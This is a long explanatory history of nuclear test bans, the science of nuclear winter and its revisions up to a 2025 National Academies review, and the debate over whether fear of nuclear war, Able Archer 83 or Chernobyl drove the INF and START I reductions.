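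France and China refused to sign. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, fourteen months after the signing, and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. France carried out about 50, the last in the mid-1970s. American analysts had predicted in early 1963 that a test ban would do little to stop new nuclear powers, but they had also wrongly thought that it might put pressure on France and China to stop testing early. More than a hundred other countries joined the treaty, which may have discouraged some of them from developing weapons, but it did not stop China's programme, the one that worried Kennedy most.

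### Testing in 2026

The 1963 treaty is still in force, and the current dispute is over underground tests. Governments completed a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and 188 have signed it. It has not taken effect because nine states whose approval it needs, including the United States, Russia and China, have not ratified it (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). The organization that would run it already operates a worldwide monitoring network but can't conduct on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force. The United States last tested in September 1992, and only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century.

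The US government now accuses China of carrying out a small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. According to NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, this was a decoupled, or muffled, test of the kind that Latter described in 1959. The Arms Control Association says that the available seismic data are inconclusive. NNSA set off a chemical explosion in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect muffled tests. Modern monitoring networks can detect much smaller explosions than those of 1963 could, so the dispute is now about smaller explosions.

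In late 2025 President Donald Trump said that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and Russia also threatened to resume testing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. By September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry was describing an order by Trump to prepare for tests as a direct threat to the current moratorium, according to RT's *Захарова* (2026). This moratorium is informal, like the one that ended in 1961, but it has lasted much longer.

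Many American specialists think resuming nuclear tests would be a mistake on military grounds alone. In *Experts* (Losey, 2025), a Defense News article, they argue that other countries would test too and catch up with what the United States already knows. McNamara made much the same argument in 1962. Brandon Williams, the head of the US nuclear weapons agency, told Congress in 2025 that he "would not advise testing" (Arms Control Association, *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*).

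The United States and China show some sign of interest in inspection. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relays a CNN report that American and Chinese officials have discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, which China reportedly proposed first. *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), a summary of Western reports by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the Americans were also willing to discuss visits to test sites, but that China still refuses any talks that could limit its growing arsenal. Feshchuk's *Эксперт оценил планы США и Китая по взаимным визитам на ядерные объекты* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman has since denied that the two governments are discussing visits.

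## What did the research on nuclear winter find, and has it held up?

Nuclear winter is the cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities could bring to much of the Earth after a nuclear war. In 1983, American scientists first calculated how severe it might be, and politicians soon argued about what it meant for the arms race. Later research has mostly supported the chain of causes the scientists described. But scientists still disagree about how much smoke a war would send high into the atmosphere, and nearly all the predicted effects depend on that amount.

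For decades, people who studied the worldwide effects of nuclear war looked at fallout, damage to the ozone layer, and dust, but nobody had worked out what the smoke would do. *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War* is a mid-1980s article from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. It describes a 1975 study in which the US National Academy of Sciences compared the dust from a large war with the dust from volcanic eruptions and expected no significant effect on the climate.

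### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion gives off a flash of heat that can ignite materials kilometres away. The blast wave that follows blows out some of the flames but starts other fires as it wrecks buildings. If there is plenty of fuel and little wind, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, in which air rushes in from every direction and rises in one hot column. Firestorms developed in about 5 percent of the fire-bomb raids of the Second World War, according to *Nuclear winter*, a 1985 review by Levi and Rothman in Physics Today.

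One of the least certain points is how much of a modern city would burn. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) notes that researchers have poor data on the fuel in cities and don't know how rubble burns or how far firefighters could limit the damage.

A few percent of the burned material turns into smoke. Part of the smoke is soot, or black carbon, and that part is much larger in oil fires than in vegetation fires. Rain that forms over a fire washes out some of the smoke, as the "black rain" at Hiroshima did. How much the rain would remove is another major unknown.

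How long the remaining smoke lasts depends on how high it rises. Rain clears smoke from the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins at about 13 kilometres over northern mid-latitudes, has almost no rain, so particles can stay there for years. A firestorm can carry smoke that high directly. Smoke can also lift itself, because soot absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which rises and carries the smoke with it. Satellites recorded smoke from Canadian forest fires doing this in 2017, according to a study cited in Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update*. But it is hard to predict how much smoke from a burning city would rise this way.

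Scientists better understand the next step, in which soot cools the ground. Soot absorbs incoming sunlight but lets most of the Earth's heat escape, the opposite of what a greenhouse gas does. Levi and Rothman use a deliberately oversimplified model to show why the soot's height matters. In their model, the ground starts at 30 °C. A smoke layer that blocks all sunlight cools the ground to 9 °C if it lies below the greenhouse gases, which still trap some heat, and to −39 °C if it lies above them.

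Land cools within days, the oceans cool much more slowly, and rainfall declines. Crops are sensitive to quite small changes. After the Tambora volcano erupted in Indonesia in 1815, the Northern Hemisphere probably cooled by an average of less than 1 °C, yet snow fell in New England the following June. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) that a cooling of 1 °C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada. A large, sudden cooling would almost certainly ruin harvests. The number of people who would starve is much harder to estimate, because it also depends on trade, food stores and how governments behave.

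### The first calculations

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks published a study in the Swedish journal *Ambio* of what a nuclear war would do to the atmosphere. They used a scenario from the journal's advisers, a war involving nearly 15,000 warheads with a total yield of 5,750 megatons. They assumed the war would burn a million square kilometres of forest, and estimated how much sunlight the smoke would block. They suspected that burning cities and oil stores would add even more smoke. They did not calculate temperatures, but they expected famine and disease among the survivors, according to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review of the debate.

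Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan then took up the problem. They had studied volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and dust storms on Mars, which also fill an atmosphere with particles. They published their results as *Nuclear Winter* in the journal Science in December 1983, and called them "necessarily imprecise". People often call the paper TTAPS, after the authors' initials.

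Their baseline case was a war of about 10,400 explosions totalling 5,000 megatons, with a fifth of the explosive power aimed at urban and industrial targets. They estimated the smoke by multiplying the area burned by the fuel burned per square metre, the share of that fuel that becomes fine smoke, and the share of the smoke that rain does not wash out.

| | Forests | City centres | Rest of cities |
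|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned (km²) | 500,000 | 12,000 | 228,000 |
| Fuel burned (kg per m²) | 5 | 100 | 15 |
| Share that becomes fine smoke | 3.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Share left after rain | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Smoke (million tonnes) | 81 | 14 | 115 |

This added up to 210 million tonnes of smoke, and smouldering fires brought the total to about 225 million. City fires produced most of it, although the forest fires covered twice the area.

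Spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, 210 million tonnes of smoke comes to about 0.8 grams above each square metre. The team assumed that each gram would absorb as much light as a black sheet of 2 square metres. This gives an optical depth, a measure of how opaque the layer is, of about 1.6 (0.8 × 2). With the sun directly overhead, 20 percent of the light (e^−1.6) escapes absorption. When the sun is 60 degrees from overhead, its light passes through twice as much smoke and only about 4 percent gets through.

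Sunlight falls exponentially as smoke increases, so extra smoke makes little difference to the light once the sky is dark. The Livermore article predicted mainly regional cooling from less than about 50 million tonnes of smoke. Above about 300 million tonnes, much of both hemispheres would probably be cold and dark, and more smoke would mostly make this last longer. The 1983 baseline fell between these figures, where the result is most sensitive to the assumptions.

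The team calculated the smoke's effect on temperature with a one-dimensional model, which treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, with no winds to move the smoke and no oceans to store heat. In the baseline case, land temperatures fell by 30 to 35 °C within a few weeks and were still below normal after a year. Smoke caused most of the drop. In a case with dust but no smoke, land cooled by an average of only about 3 °C in the first year. The team knew that leaving out the oceans exaggerated the cooling, and estimated that including them would reduce it by about 30 percent in the middle of continents and 70 percent near coasts.

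The most disputed case was a war in which 1,000 explosions totalling 100 megatons hit only city centres. Temperatures fell about as sharply as in the baseline, which had fifty times the explosive power. Sagan inferred a "very rough threshold" for severe effects at a few hundred explosions over cities. If he was right, even a small part of either arsenal could cause a climatic disaster.

Levi and Rothman found that this case depended on unusually pessimistic assumptions. The team had raised the amount of fuel, the size of city centres and the smoke from each tonne burned, which together gave nearly ten times as much smoke as the baseline figures would have for the same fires. Sagan described the targets in this low-megaton war as the centres of 100 large cities, but Levi and Rothman estimated that the burned area equalled the centres of about 1,000 cities, in which more than 500 million people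 lived.

### The Soviet calculations

Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, at the Computing Centre of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Moscow, published their own climate simulations in 1983. They used a three-dimensional model, which simulates the atmosphere across the globe as well as at different heights, and also found severe cooling over land. Sagan thanked Aleksandrov and other Soviet colleagues for organizing "independent confirmations".

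The Soviet and American results were only partly independent. According to the Livermore article, the groups that tested the American result with better climate models, including the one in Moscow, kept most of the original assumptions about the amount and kind of smoke. The Soviet work therefore supported the claim that a thick layer of smoke would chill the continents, but it could not show that a war would produce such a layer. By 1984 Aleksandrov and Stenchikov were also publishing jointly with American climate modellers.

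The US Defense Department complained in 1985 that the Soviet response had been "to mirror back to us our own technical analysis" and to use it for propaganda. The department had an interest in playing down the Soviet work, but its complaint was largely right about the smoke analysis.

### How the estimates changed in the 1980s

The first three-dimensional models still predicted severe cooling. Covey, Schneider and Thompson (1984), in *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*, found that the interiors of continents could fall well below freezing within days in any season. But they assumed an optical depth of 3, almost twice the 1983 baseline, and kept the smoke in place for one to three weeks.

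Later models, which simulated how the smoke would move, made some parts of the forecast milder and others worse. When Livermore scientists injected smoke over five places in a simulated July, the ground beneath it cooled by as much as 30 to 35 °C, but large areas hardly changed at first. After about a month, the smoke had spread almost evenly. With a tenth as much smoke, only a few places cooled, and by just a few degrees. Another model included self-lofting, the rise of smoke as sunlight heats it, which the early work had left out. With it, ten times as much smoke remained in the air after three weeks in July, and three times as much in January.

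The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the American academies, announced its review in December 1984 and confirmed that a nuclear winter was possible. Its central estimate was 180 million tonnes of smoke, close to the 1983 estimate, but it thought anything from 20 million to 650 million was plausible. By Livermore's thresholds, the lowest figure would mean mostly regional effects and the highest a catastrophe in both hemispheres. Levi and Rothman's range was 4 million to 318 million tonnes. These reviewers had not refuted nuclear winter, but they could not say that a large war would certainly cause one.

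SCOPE, an international scientific committee on environmental problems, concluded that the effects of smoke depended more on the number of explosions over cities and industrial centres than on anything else about the war, so total megatonnage was a poor guide. Turco (1986), in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, wrote that the theory was now much better supported, since SCOPE and panels in the United States and Canada had all called nuclear winter a clear possibility. He was an author of the original paper, so not a neutral judge, but he also reported a result that went against it. Small and Bush had found 10 to 100 times less fuel around rural targets than earlier studies had assumed. SCOPE raised their figure about tenfold, but cities mattered more than forests under either estimate.

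The best-known revision came from Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had worked on the alarming 1984 result. In *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), they used a three-dimensional model with oceans. They found changes closer to a "nuclear fall", apocalyptic only in the very worst case (Ossoff 2016, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). This undermined the idea of months of deep summer frost across whole continents.

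The milder forecast of a nuclear "fall" was less reassuring about food. Sagan had cited an estimate that a cooling of 12 to 15 °C would wipe out American wheat and corn, even if farms were otherwise undamaged. Crops can fail without the ground freezing for months, so "fall" described the temperatures better than the possible harvest.

Some scientists thought the episode had damaged their profession. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a blog post from a sceptical site, quotes the climatologist Kerry Emanuel, who wrote in 1986 that the subject was "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". Critics fairly objected to claims that human extinction was possible, which went far beyond what a one-dimensional model could support. But the paper in *Science* had stated its main simplifications and estimated the effect of the most important one, leaving out the oceans.

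### New models and smaller wars

Research almost stopped after the Cold War and resumed in 2007. Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Toon, Turco and others now had global models that linked the atmosphere to the oceans, land and sea ice. Some of them simulated a large war between the United States and Russia. In their simulation, the average global temperature stayed 7 to 8 °C lower for several years and was still 4 °C lower after a decade.

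Comparing single-digit falls like these with the much larger early forecasts, as sceptics do, is misleading because the early figures were for land temperatures in the first weeks, while the newer ones are averages over the whole globe, including the oceans. For scale, Sagan gave about 10 °C as the typical cooling in an ice age. The cooling in the newer result is less extreme at its peak but lasts much longer, and would probably be at least as bad for farming.

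The group also studied a war in which India and Pakistan explode about 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs over each other's cities. The researchers assumed that this would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Livermore had once put the threshold for effects beyond a region at ten times that amount. The estimates differ mainly because soot in the newer models rises 40 kilometres or more and stays up for years. In 2014 Michael Mills and colleagues found that global temperatures would fall by 1.1 °C in the first year and by 1.6 °C after five years. Growing seasons would be 10 to 40 days shorter for five years.

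These effects could cause hunger even in countries that took no part in the war, though they are not a nuclear winter in the original sense. In 2022 Xia and colleagues published a study of global famine after a nuclear war. Recent research suggests that the effects could kill "hundreds of millions or billions" of people, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams, an American news site. Any such figure depends on uncertain estimates of soot, and on further assumptions about crops, trade and whether countries would share their food. These totals are better treated as possible consequences of a given amount of soot than as forecasts of what a war would do.

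### Would the soot rise?

In 2018 Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which also designs American nuclear weapons, challenged the South Asian results. They used the same war scenario and climate model as Mills, but simulated how the fires would burn and how high the smoke would rise. They found modest effects in the first few years and little afterwards, and wrote that "none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter effect."

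Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the fire simulated at Los Alamos was not typical of the mass fires a nuclear attack would start in crowded Indian and Pakistani cities. The two groups disagreed mainly about how much fuel there would be and whether a firestorm would form. A firestorm would send far more smoke into the stratosphere.

Wagman and colleagues at Livermore then ran their own simulations. They found that smoke would rise higher and cool the climate more than Los Alamos had calculated, but for a shorter time than Mills had found. They also tested how the height of the smoke changed with the amount of fuel. Their result suggests that neither of the other studies should be the default, though it doesn't settle the argument.

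Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted them. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced how they judge the uncertainties. That may be partly true, but modellers at Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories, broadly confirmed the climate effects of smoke in the 1980s, and their results after 2018 fell between those of the two sides. Scientists who began this research out of concern about the arms race also had a political interest.

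The physical evidence about city fires is also mixed. Ossoff cites a 2010 US government report that found firestorms much less likely in modern American cities, partly because they contain less burnable material per unit of area. But Turco estimated in 1986 that the industrialized countries had about 400 million tonnes of plastics and synthetic fibres in use, which can produce a lot of black smoke. Researchers have often assumed that a city's fuel grows in proportion to its population, and that each bomb would burn about 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima. They have done little to test either assumption for modern cities.

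In 1991 the Iraqi army set fire to some 700 oil wells in Kuwait, and the original TTAPS team predicted effects on the global climate, according to Skeptoid, a podcast about popular science claims. The prediction was wrong because the many separate plumes did not rise high enough, and the cooling stayed local. This confirmed how much depends on the height the smoke reaches. The fires were a weak test of nuclear winter itself, since they produced only about a million tonnes of smoke over eight months and never formed a single mass fire.

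### The position in 2026

Congress asked the National Academies for a new assessment, which they published in June 2025. The committee reviewed existing research but ran no models itself, and it did not consider radioactive fallout. It found the largest uncertainties in the first step, the fires and their smoke, and in the last, the effects on ecosystems and human societies. Errors also accumulate from one step to the next.

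The committee thought many earlier studies had imagined wars too big for today's arsenals. Some researchers had also assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal, whereas the committee thought it more likely that a country would use about half. It proposed four cases for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. Even the largest has about a fifth as many explosions as the 1983 baseline. The Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that committee members at the launch urged researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases.

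Ross's summary fairly describes the state of the science. Researchers largely agree that a large amount of soot in the upper troposphere and stratosphere would cool the whole planet substantially, but they disagree about whether the fires would put it there. The disagreement is sharpest for a war between India and Pakistan, which both weapons laboratories simulated. If a war burned hundreds of large cities, dangerous cooling seems likely, because the soot estimates could be much further off without changing that conclusion. But nobody can yet give a reliable figure for the cooling, and the threshold that Sagan proposed in 1983 remains unproven.

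The committee recommended that several teams run their models on the same cases, as climate scientists already do for global warming, to find where their results differ. A United Nations scientific panel is preparing a report, due in 2027, on the effects of nuclear war. It will be the UN's first study of the environmental effects since 1988.

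## Did fear of nuclear war bring about the arms reductions of the 1980s?

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev both feared nuclear war, which helps explain why they wanted deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Between 1987 and 1991, their countries agreed to give up thousands of them. The timing of these agreements owes more to the change of leadership in Moscow than to fear. The best-known scares of the period, a NATO exercise in November 1983 and the first nuclear winter studies, came four years before the INF Treaty and more than seven before START I. Among the terms of the two treaties, only the inspections have a plausible link to a particular scare, the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986.

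### From the autumn of 1983 to START I

US-Soviet relations were already poor by 1983. Reagan had taken office in 1981 determined to rebuild American forces, and in March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. NATO was preparing to put new American missiles in Western Europe to counter the Soviet SS-20s aimed at it. The Pershing II worried Soviet leaders most because of its very short flight time. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. NATO held its exercise Able Archer 83 in early November. When the first new missiles arrived later that month, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on medium-range weapons.

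In a conciliatory speech on 16 January 1984, Reagan said that the two countries' foremost common interest was to avoid war and reduce arms. Talks did not resume until March 1985, the month Gorbachev became Soviet leader. Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests that August, and in November he met Reagan in Geneva, where they declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". On 15 January 1986, Gorbachev published a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. It would begin by halving the weapons that could reach the other side's territory and removing medium-range missiles from Europe.

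The two men came close to agreeing on much of this at Reykjavik, Iceland, that October. Zubok writes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that Reagan did not consult the Pentagon or America's allies before proposing to eliminate all nuclear weapons by 1996. Gorbachev accepted on condition that the United States give up its plans to test parts of SDI in space. Reagan refused, and the summit ended with nothing signed. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the condition for medium-range missiles, and the two countries signed the INF Treaty that December. They did not agree on long-range weapons until July 1991, when George H. W. Bush was president.

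### What the treaties cut and how inspectors checked

The INF Treaty grew out of an offer Reagan made in November 1981, which officials called the zero option. The United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled the ones it had aimed at Western Europe. The final treaty covered such missiles worldwide and added shorter-range ones. The two sides destroyed about 2,700 missiles, according to von Hippel's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (2026). More than two-thirds of them were Soviet.

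In 1963, Khrushchev had refused to allow more than three inspections a year. Under the INF Treaty, each side's inspectors checked the declared numbers at the other's bases and then watched the missiles being destroyed. For thirteen years they could also visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end. Each side kept inspectors permanently at the gates of one former missile plant in the other's country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

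START I limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads. Von Hippel estimates that in 1985 the United States had about 12,000 and the Soviet Union about 10,000. The real cut was smaller than the difference between these figures, because the treaty undercounted many bomber weapons. The Americans also refused to include nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines, and gave only an unverified commitment not to deploy more than 880 of them. For the weapons it did limit, START I allowed a dozen kinds of on-site inspection, including counts of the warheads on a missile. Each side also had to share almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights. Reagan had complained in 1985 that the Soviet Union was encrypting these signals.

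A third set of cuts involved no treaty. In the autumn of 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, Bush worried about the security of its nuclear weapons. He ordered most American short-range weapons withdrawn from abroad, including more than 3,000 from NATO countries, and Gorbachev replied by promising to remove such weapons from Soviet ground forces. This is probably the period's clearest case of fear leading quickly to cuts. But Bush feared that Moscow would lose control of its weapons, not that it would attack, and by then the two governments were barely rivals.

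### Did Able Archer nearly start a war?

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. In the 1983 script, Soviet forces invaded Yugoslavia, Finland, Norway and West Germany and used chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. That year the planners had also changed the message formats and added a simulated rise through the alert levels, so Soviet listeners had more reason than usual to pay attention.

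Much of the case that the exercise almost caused a war comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He recalled seeing a telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, and concluded that Moscow feared the countdown to a nuclear attack might have begun. Leonard Perroots, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, wrote in a 1989 memo that a Soviet air army had gone on an alert that included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots had advised against raising the American alert level in response. His memo led the president's intelligence advisory board to investigate. After more than 75 interviews, the board reported in 1990 that it had "little doubt" the Soviets had been "genuinely worried".

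The National Security Archive, which spent 12 years getting the board's report declassified, also points to a February 1984 article in a confidential journal of the Soviet General Staff, in which a colonel wrote that NATO's 1983 exercises had been hard to tell from real preparations for a large attack. In 2025 the State Department removed Perroots's memo from its official history of the period, after the courts upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original.

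Simon Miles, a historian at Duke University, thinks the scare is largely a myth. *The War Scare That Wasn't* draws on East German and Czechoslovak archives and on interviews with Soviet officers. East German intelligence had the exercise's script in advance and reported that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. Soviet forces ended their alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons, when frightened commanders would have stayed on alert. Nobody has found Gordievsky's telegram. The KGB's programme for detecting a surprise attack, RYaN, which some historians think raised the alarm, was still a research project and had no final list of warning signs until 1986.

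The Politburo, the small committee that ran the Soviet Union, discussed mainly domestic matters at its next two meetings. But on 24 November it decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down another foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace. This decision was a response to the shooting down of the airliner, not to the exercise, and Nye would call it simple learning.

Miles has the stronger evidence about the top leadership. The evidence about the military is more mixed, since some air units did go on alert, and retired officers had little reason to admit to panic decades later. The KGB's archives are still closed to most scholars. But Gorbachev, who was a member of the Politburo in 1983, said afterwards that the matter had not come up there, and a fear that never reached the Politburo can't explain its later decisions.

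There was a broader fear of war in the Soviet Union at the time, and the government encouraged it. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) argues that Soviet leaders did so to turn opinion against the new American missiles. "We scared our own people," a Kremlin foreign policy adviser admitted.

### What frightened Reagan

Reagan might have changed course because he believed that Soviet leaders were afraid, whether or not they were. On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise ended, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them it had no such intention. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) quotes him as finding the episode "really scary". But his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, told the CIA in 1988 that Reagan had thought the Soviet leaders were either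 pretending to be afraid or paranoid in ways he could not let bother him. The diary is better evidence, because Reagan wrote it at the time and for himself.

Reagan had also seen *The Day After*, a television film in which Soviet nuclear weapons destroy Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his diary on 10 October that it left him "greatly depressed".

But Reagan had begun to change before either event. He first said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" in a radio address in April 1982. In 1983, some months before the January 1984 speech, the White House recruited Jack Matlock, a Soviet specialist, and told him that "the president's decided it's time to negotiate with the Soviets". Matlock later wrote most of the speech. The speech also came at the start of an election year, and Richard Wirthlin, one of Reagan's strategists, thought public fear of nuclear war was "a huge vulnerability"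 for him.

The film and the exercise probably made Reagan more sincere about reassuring Moscow. They did not produce an agreement, since the Soviets stayed away from the talks for more than a year. Reagan did not ease his terms much either. In February 1985 he said he would continue SDI research even if the Soviet Union accepted the deep cuts he had proposed.

### Nuclear winter in Washington

Carl Sagan presented the theory of nuclear winter to the public on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a Sunday supplement that reached more than 10 million Americans. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* reported that disarmament campaigners applauded the findings and predicted that many people would now join them. In a 1985 news clip reproduced by Retro Report, a maker of history documentaries, Democratic congressman Timothy Wirth said the theory meant "we shouldn't build more,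 but we should build less".

Reagan thought the scientists might be right about nuclear winter but came to a different conclusion. In an interview on 11 February 1985, he was asked whether SDI should protect cities or only missile sites (Reagan Library, 1985). He called nuclear winter "possible" and recalled a volcanic eruption in the 1800s that had brought snow in July. If one volcano could do that, he asked, what would a whole nuclear exchange do? He replied that the United States needed a defence that would keep missiles from reaching any target.

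In the Pentagon's report to Congress a month later, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, Weinberger (1985) accepted that a large war might cool the Earth but wrote that this only strengthened the case for existing policy. Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, believed that deterrence prevented nuclear war and required modern weapons. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which would start fewer fires. He refused to rely on nuclear winter itself to deter a Soviet attack, because nobody knew whether Soviet leaders believed in it. He also argued that even a simple missile defence might limit the damage to the climate more than any cuts Moscow was likely to accept soon.

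Weinberger had a point about the cuts, which would still have left each side with thousands of warheads. His case for missile defence was weaker. If the Soviet Union had fired 10,000 warheads and a defence had stopped 95 percent, 500 would still have got through. By Sagan's rough threshold, that many could cause severe effects if they hit cities.

Sagan argued about the theory with Richard Perle, Weinberger's assistant secretary, at a congressional hearing that March. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*, Sagan suggested that a joint American and Soviet team study it further. Perle rejected the idea, saying that Soviet scientists let politics taint their findings. Edward Teller, another prominent critic of the theory, supported SDI and had opposed the 1963 test ban.

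The prospect of nuclear winter changed the debate in Washington more than it changed policy. Officials could accept the danger without committing to reduce the arsenals, and Reagan used it to defend the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme over which the Reykjavik summit later failed.

### Nuclear winter in Moscow

Soviet newspapers were covering the theory of nuclear winter by December 1983, when American and Soviet scientists discussed the consequences of nuclear war at a forum in Washington. Gorbachev almost certainly knew about the theory when he took power. It is harder to say whether it affected his decisions, because most of the evidence comes from much later.

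Zubok quotes a 1994 interview in which Gorbachev recalled taking charge of the Soviet arsenal in 1985. Gorbachev said that a thousandth of it could have destroyed all life on Earth, and added, "And I knew the report on 'nuclear winter.'" He went further in a 2000 interview with Salon, calling the work of Russian and American climate modellers "a great stimulus to us". Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports a statement closer to the events, from 1988, when Gorbachev named Sagan to Reagan as a major influence. But the two leaders had already signed the INF Treaty by then, and Gorbachev also had a diplomatic reason to praise a famous American.

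Gorbachev made a related argument to former president Richard Nixon in 1986. He said a weaker country could explode all its nuclear weapons on its own territory, which would be suicide for it and "a slow killing for the adversary". This assumes that the explosions would do harm far away. But he said it soon after the Chernobyl accident, so he may have been thinking more of radiation than of smoke.

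Some climate scientists have claimed much more. In a passage quoted in Sovietologist's *Did Nuclear Winter End the Arms Race?* (2008), Alan Robock and his colleagues attribute the end of the arms race to the debate over nuclear winter and the direct effects of nuclear war, noting that warhead numbers began to fall about five years before the Soviet Union broke up. Sovietologist, who has studied Soviet views of nuclear war, replies that no historian of the Soviet Union makes this argument and that he has never seen evidence that nuclear winter influenced Soviet strategy.

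That objection is strong against the idea that the theory changed Soviet war plans, but less so against the idea that it influenced Gorbachev, who took little interest in nuclear strategy and would not have left traces of his thinking in military documents. The terms of the treaties are a better test of the theory's influence. The 1963 test ban had closely matched the danger from fallout, but START I left each side far above Sagan's threshold, and the INF Treaty removed weapons because of where they were and how fast they could strike. If nuclear winter mattered, it gave Gorbachev another reason to want fewer weapons but did not determine how many.

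Scientists had a clearer effect through practical advice. In April 1986 von Hippel, an American physicist, visited Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who advised Gorbachev. Von Hippel recalls in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, 2021) that Velikhov asked at once whether he had any ideas. Von Hippel said he knew people interested in monitoring the Soviet test site, and Velikhov replied, "Let's invite them to Moscow!" By July a private American environmental group was setting up seismic stations around the site in Kazakhstan. Velikhov and his colleague Roald Sagdeev also told Gorbachev that the Soviet Union could defeat SDI with much cheaper countermeasures. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, said much the same at a conference in Moscow in February 1987, the month Gorbachev stopped making the INF Treaty depend on SDI.

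### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material over a large area. Troops helped with the clean-up, and the government resettled many people. Zubok writes that the effort reminded senior officials of the Second World War. For decades the Soviet government had used the memory of that war to justify secrecy and a large arsenal, but Chernobyl seemed to be an argument against both. Eduard Shevardnadze, then foreign minister, later wrote that the accident "tore the blindfold from our eyes".

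Gorbachev gave it similar weight. In *If you don't get rid of nuclear weapons, then sooner or later* (Mohr and Schepp, 2015), he said that it gave the Soviet leaders "a rather precise idea" of what nuclear war would do. He did not mention nuclear winter in that interview. In the 1980s, he allowed the Soviet press to debate nuclear dangers openly for the first time, and he told his colleagues after the Reykjavik summit that it had shaken him as much as Chernobyl had.

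The Chernobyl accident came too late to explain Gorbachev's wish for deep cuts, since he had published his abolition plan three months earlier. It better explains why he accepted inspections. Later in 1986, at talks in Stockholm on conventional forces, the Soviet Union agreed for the first time to on-site inspection under an arms control agreement. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev said he would go as far on verification as it took to remove American doubts. But Chernobyl probably sped up a change that had already begun, because the January plan had also mentioned on-site inspection.

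Chernobyl mainly frightened the Soviets. In an assurance game, fear on one side should not be enough to produce restraint. It may have been enough in 1986 because Reagan already wanted large cuts and had made verification his main condition for them.

Secrecy had also become less useful, because the Soviet Union no longer had a small arsenal to hide, as it had under Khrushchev.

### Explanations that need no close call

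Four other explanations do not depend on any particular scare.

| Explanation | Does it explain the timing? | The depth of the cuts? | The inspections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet economic strain | Partly | Partly | No |
| American buildup | Poorly | Partly, for the INF Treaty | No |
| Peace movements | Partly | Partly, for the INF Treaty | No |
| Gorbachev's outlook | Yes | Yes | Yes |

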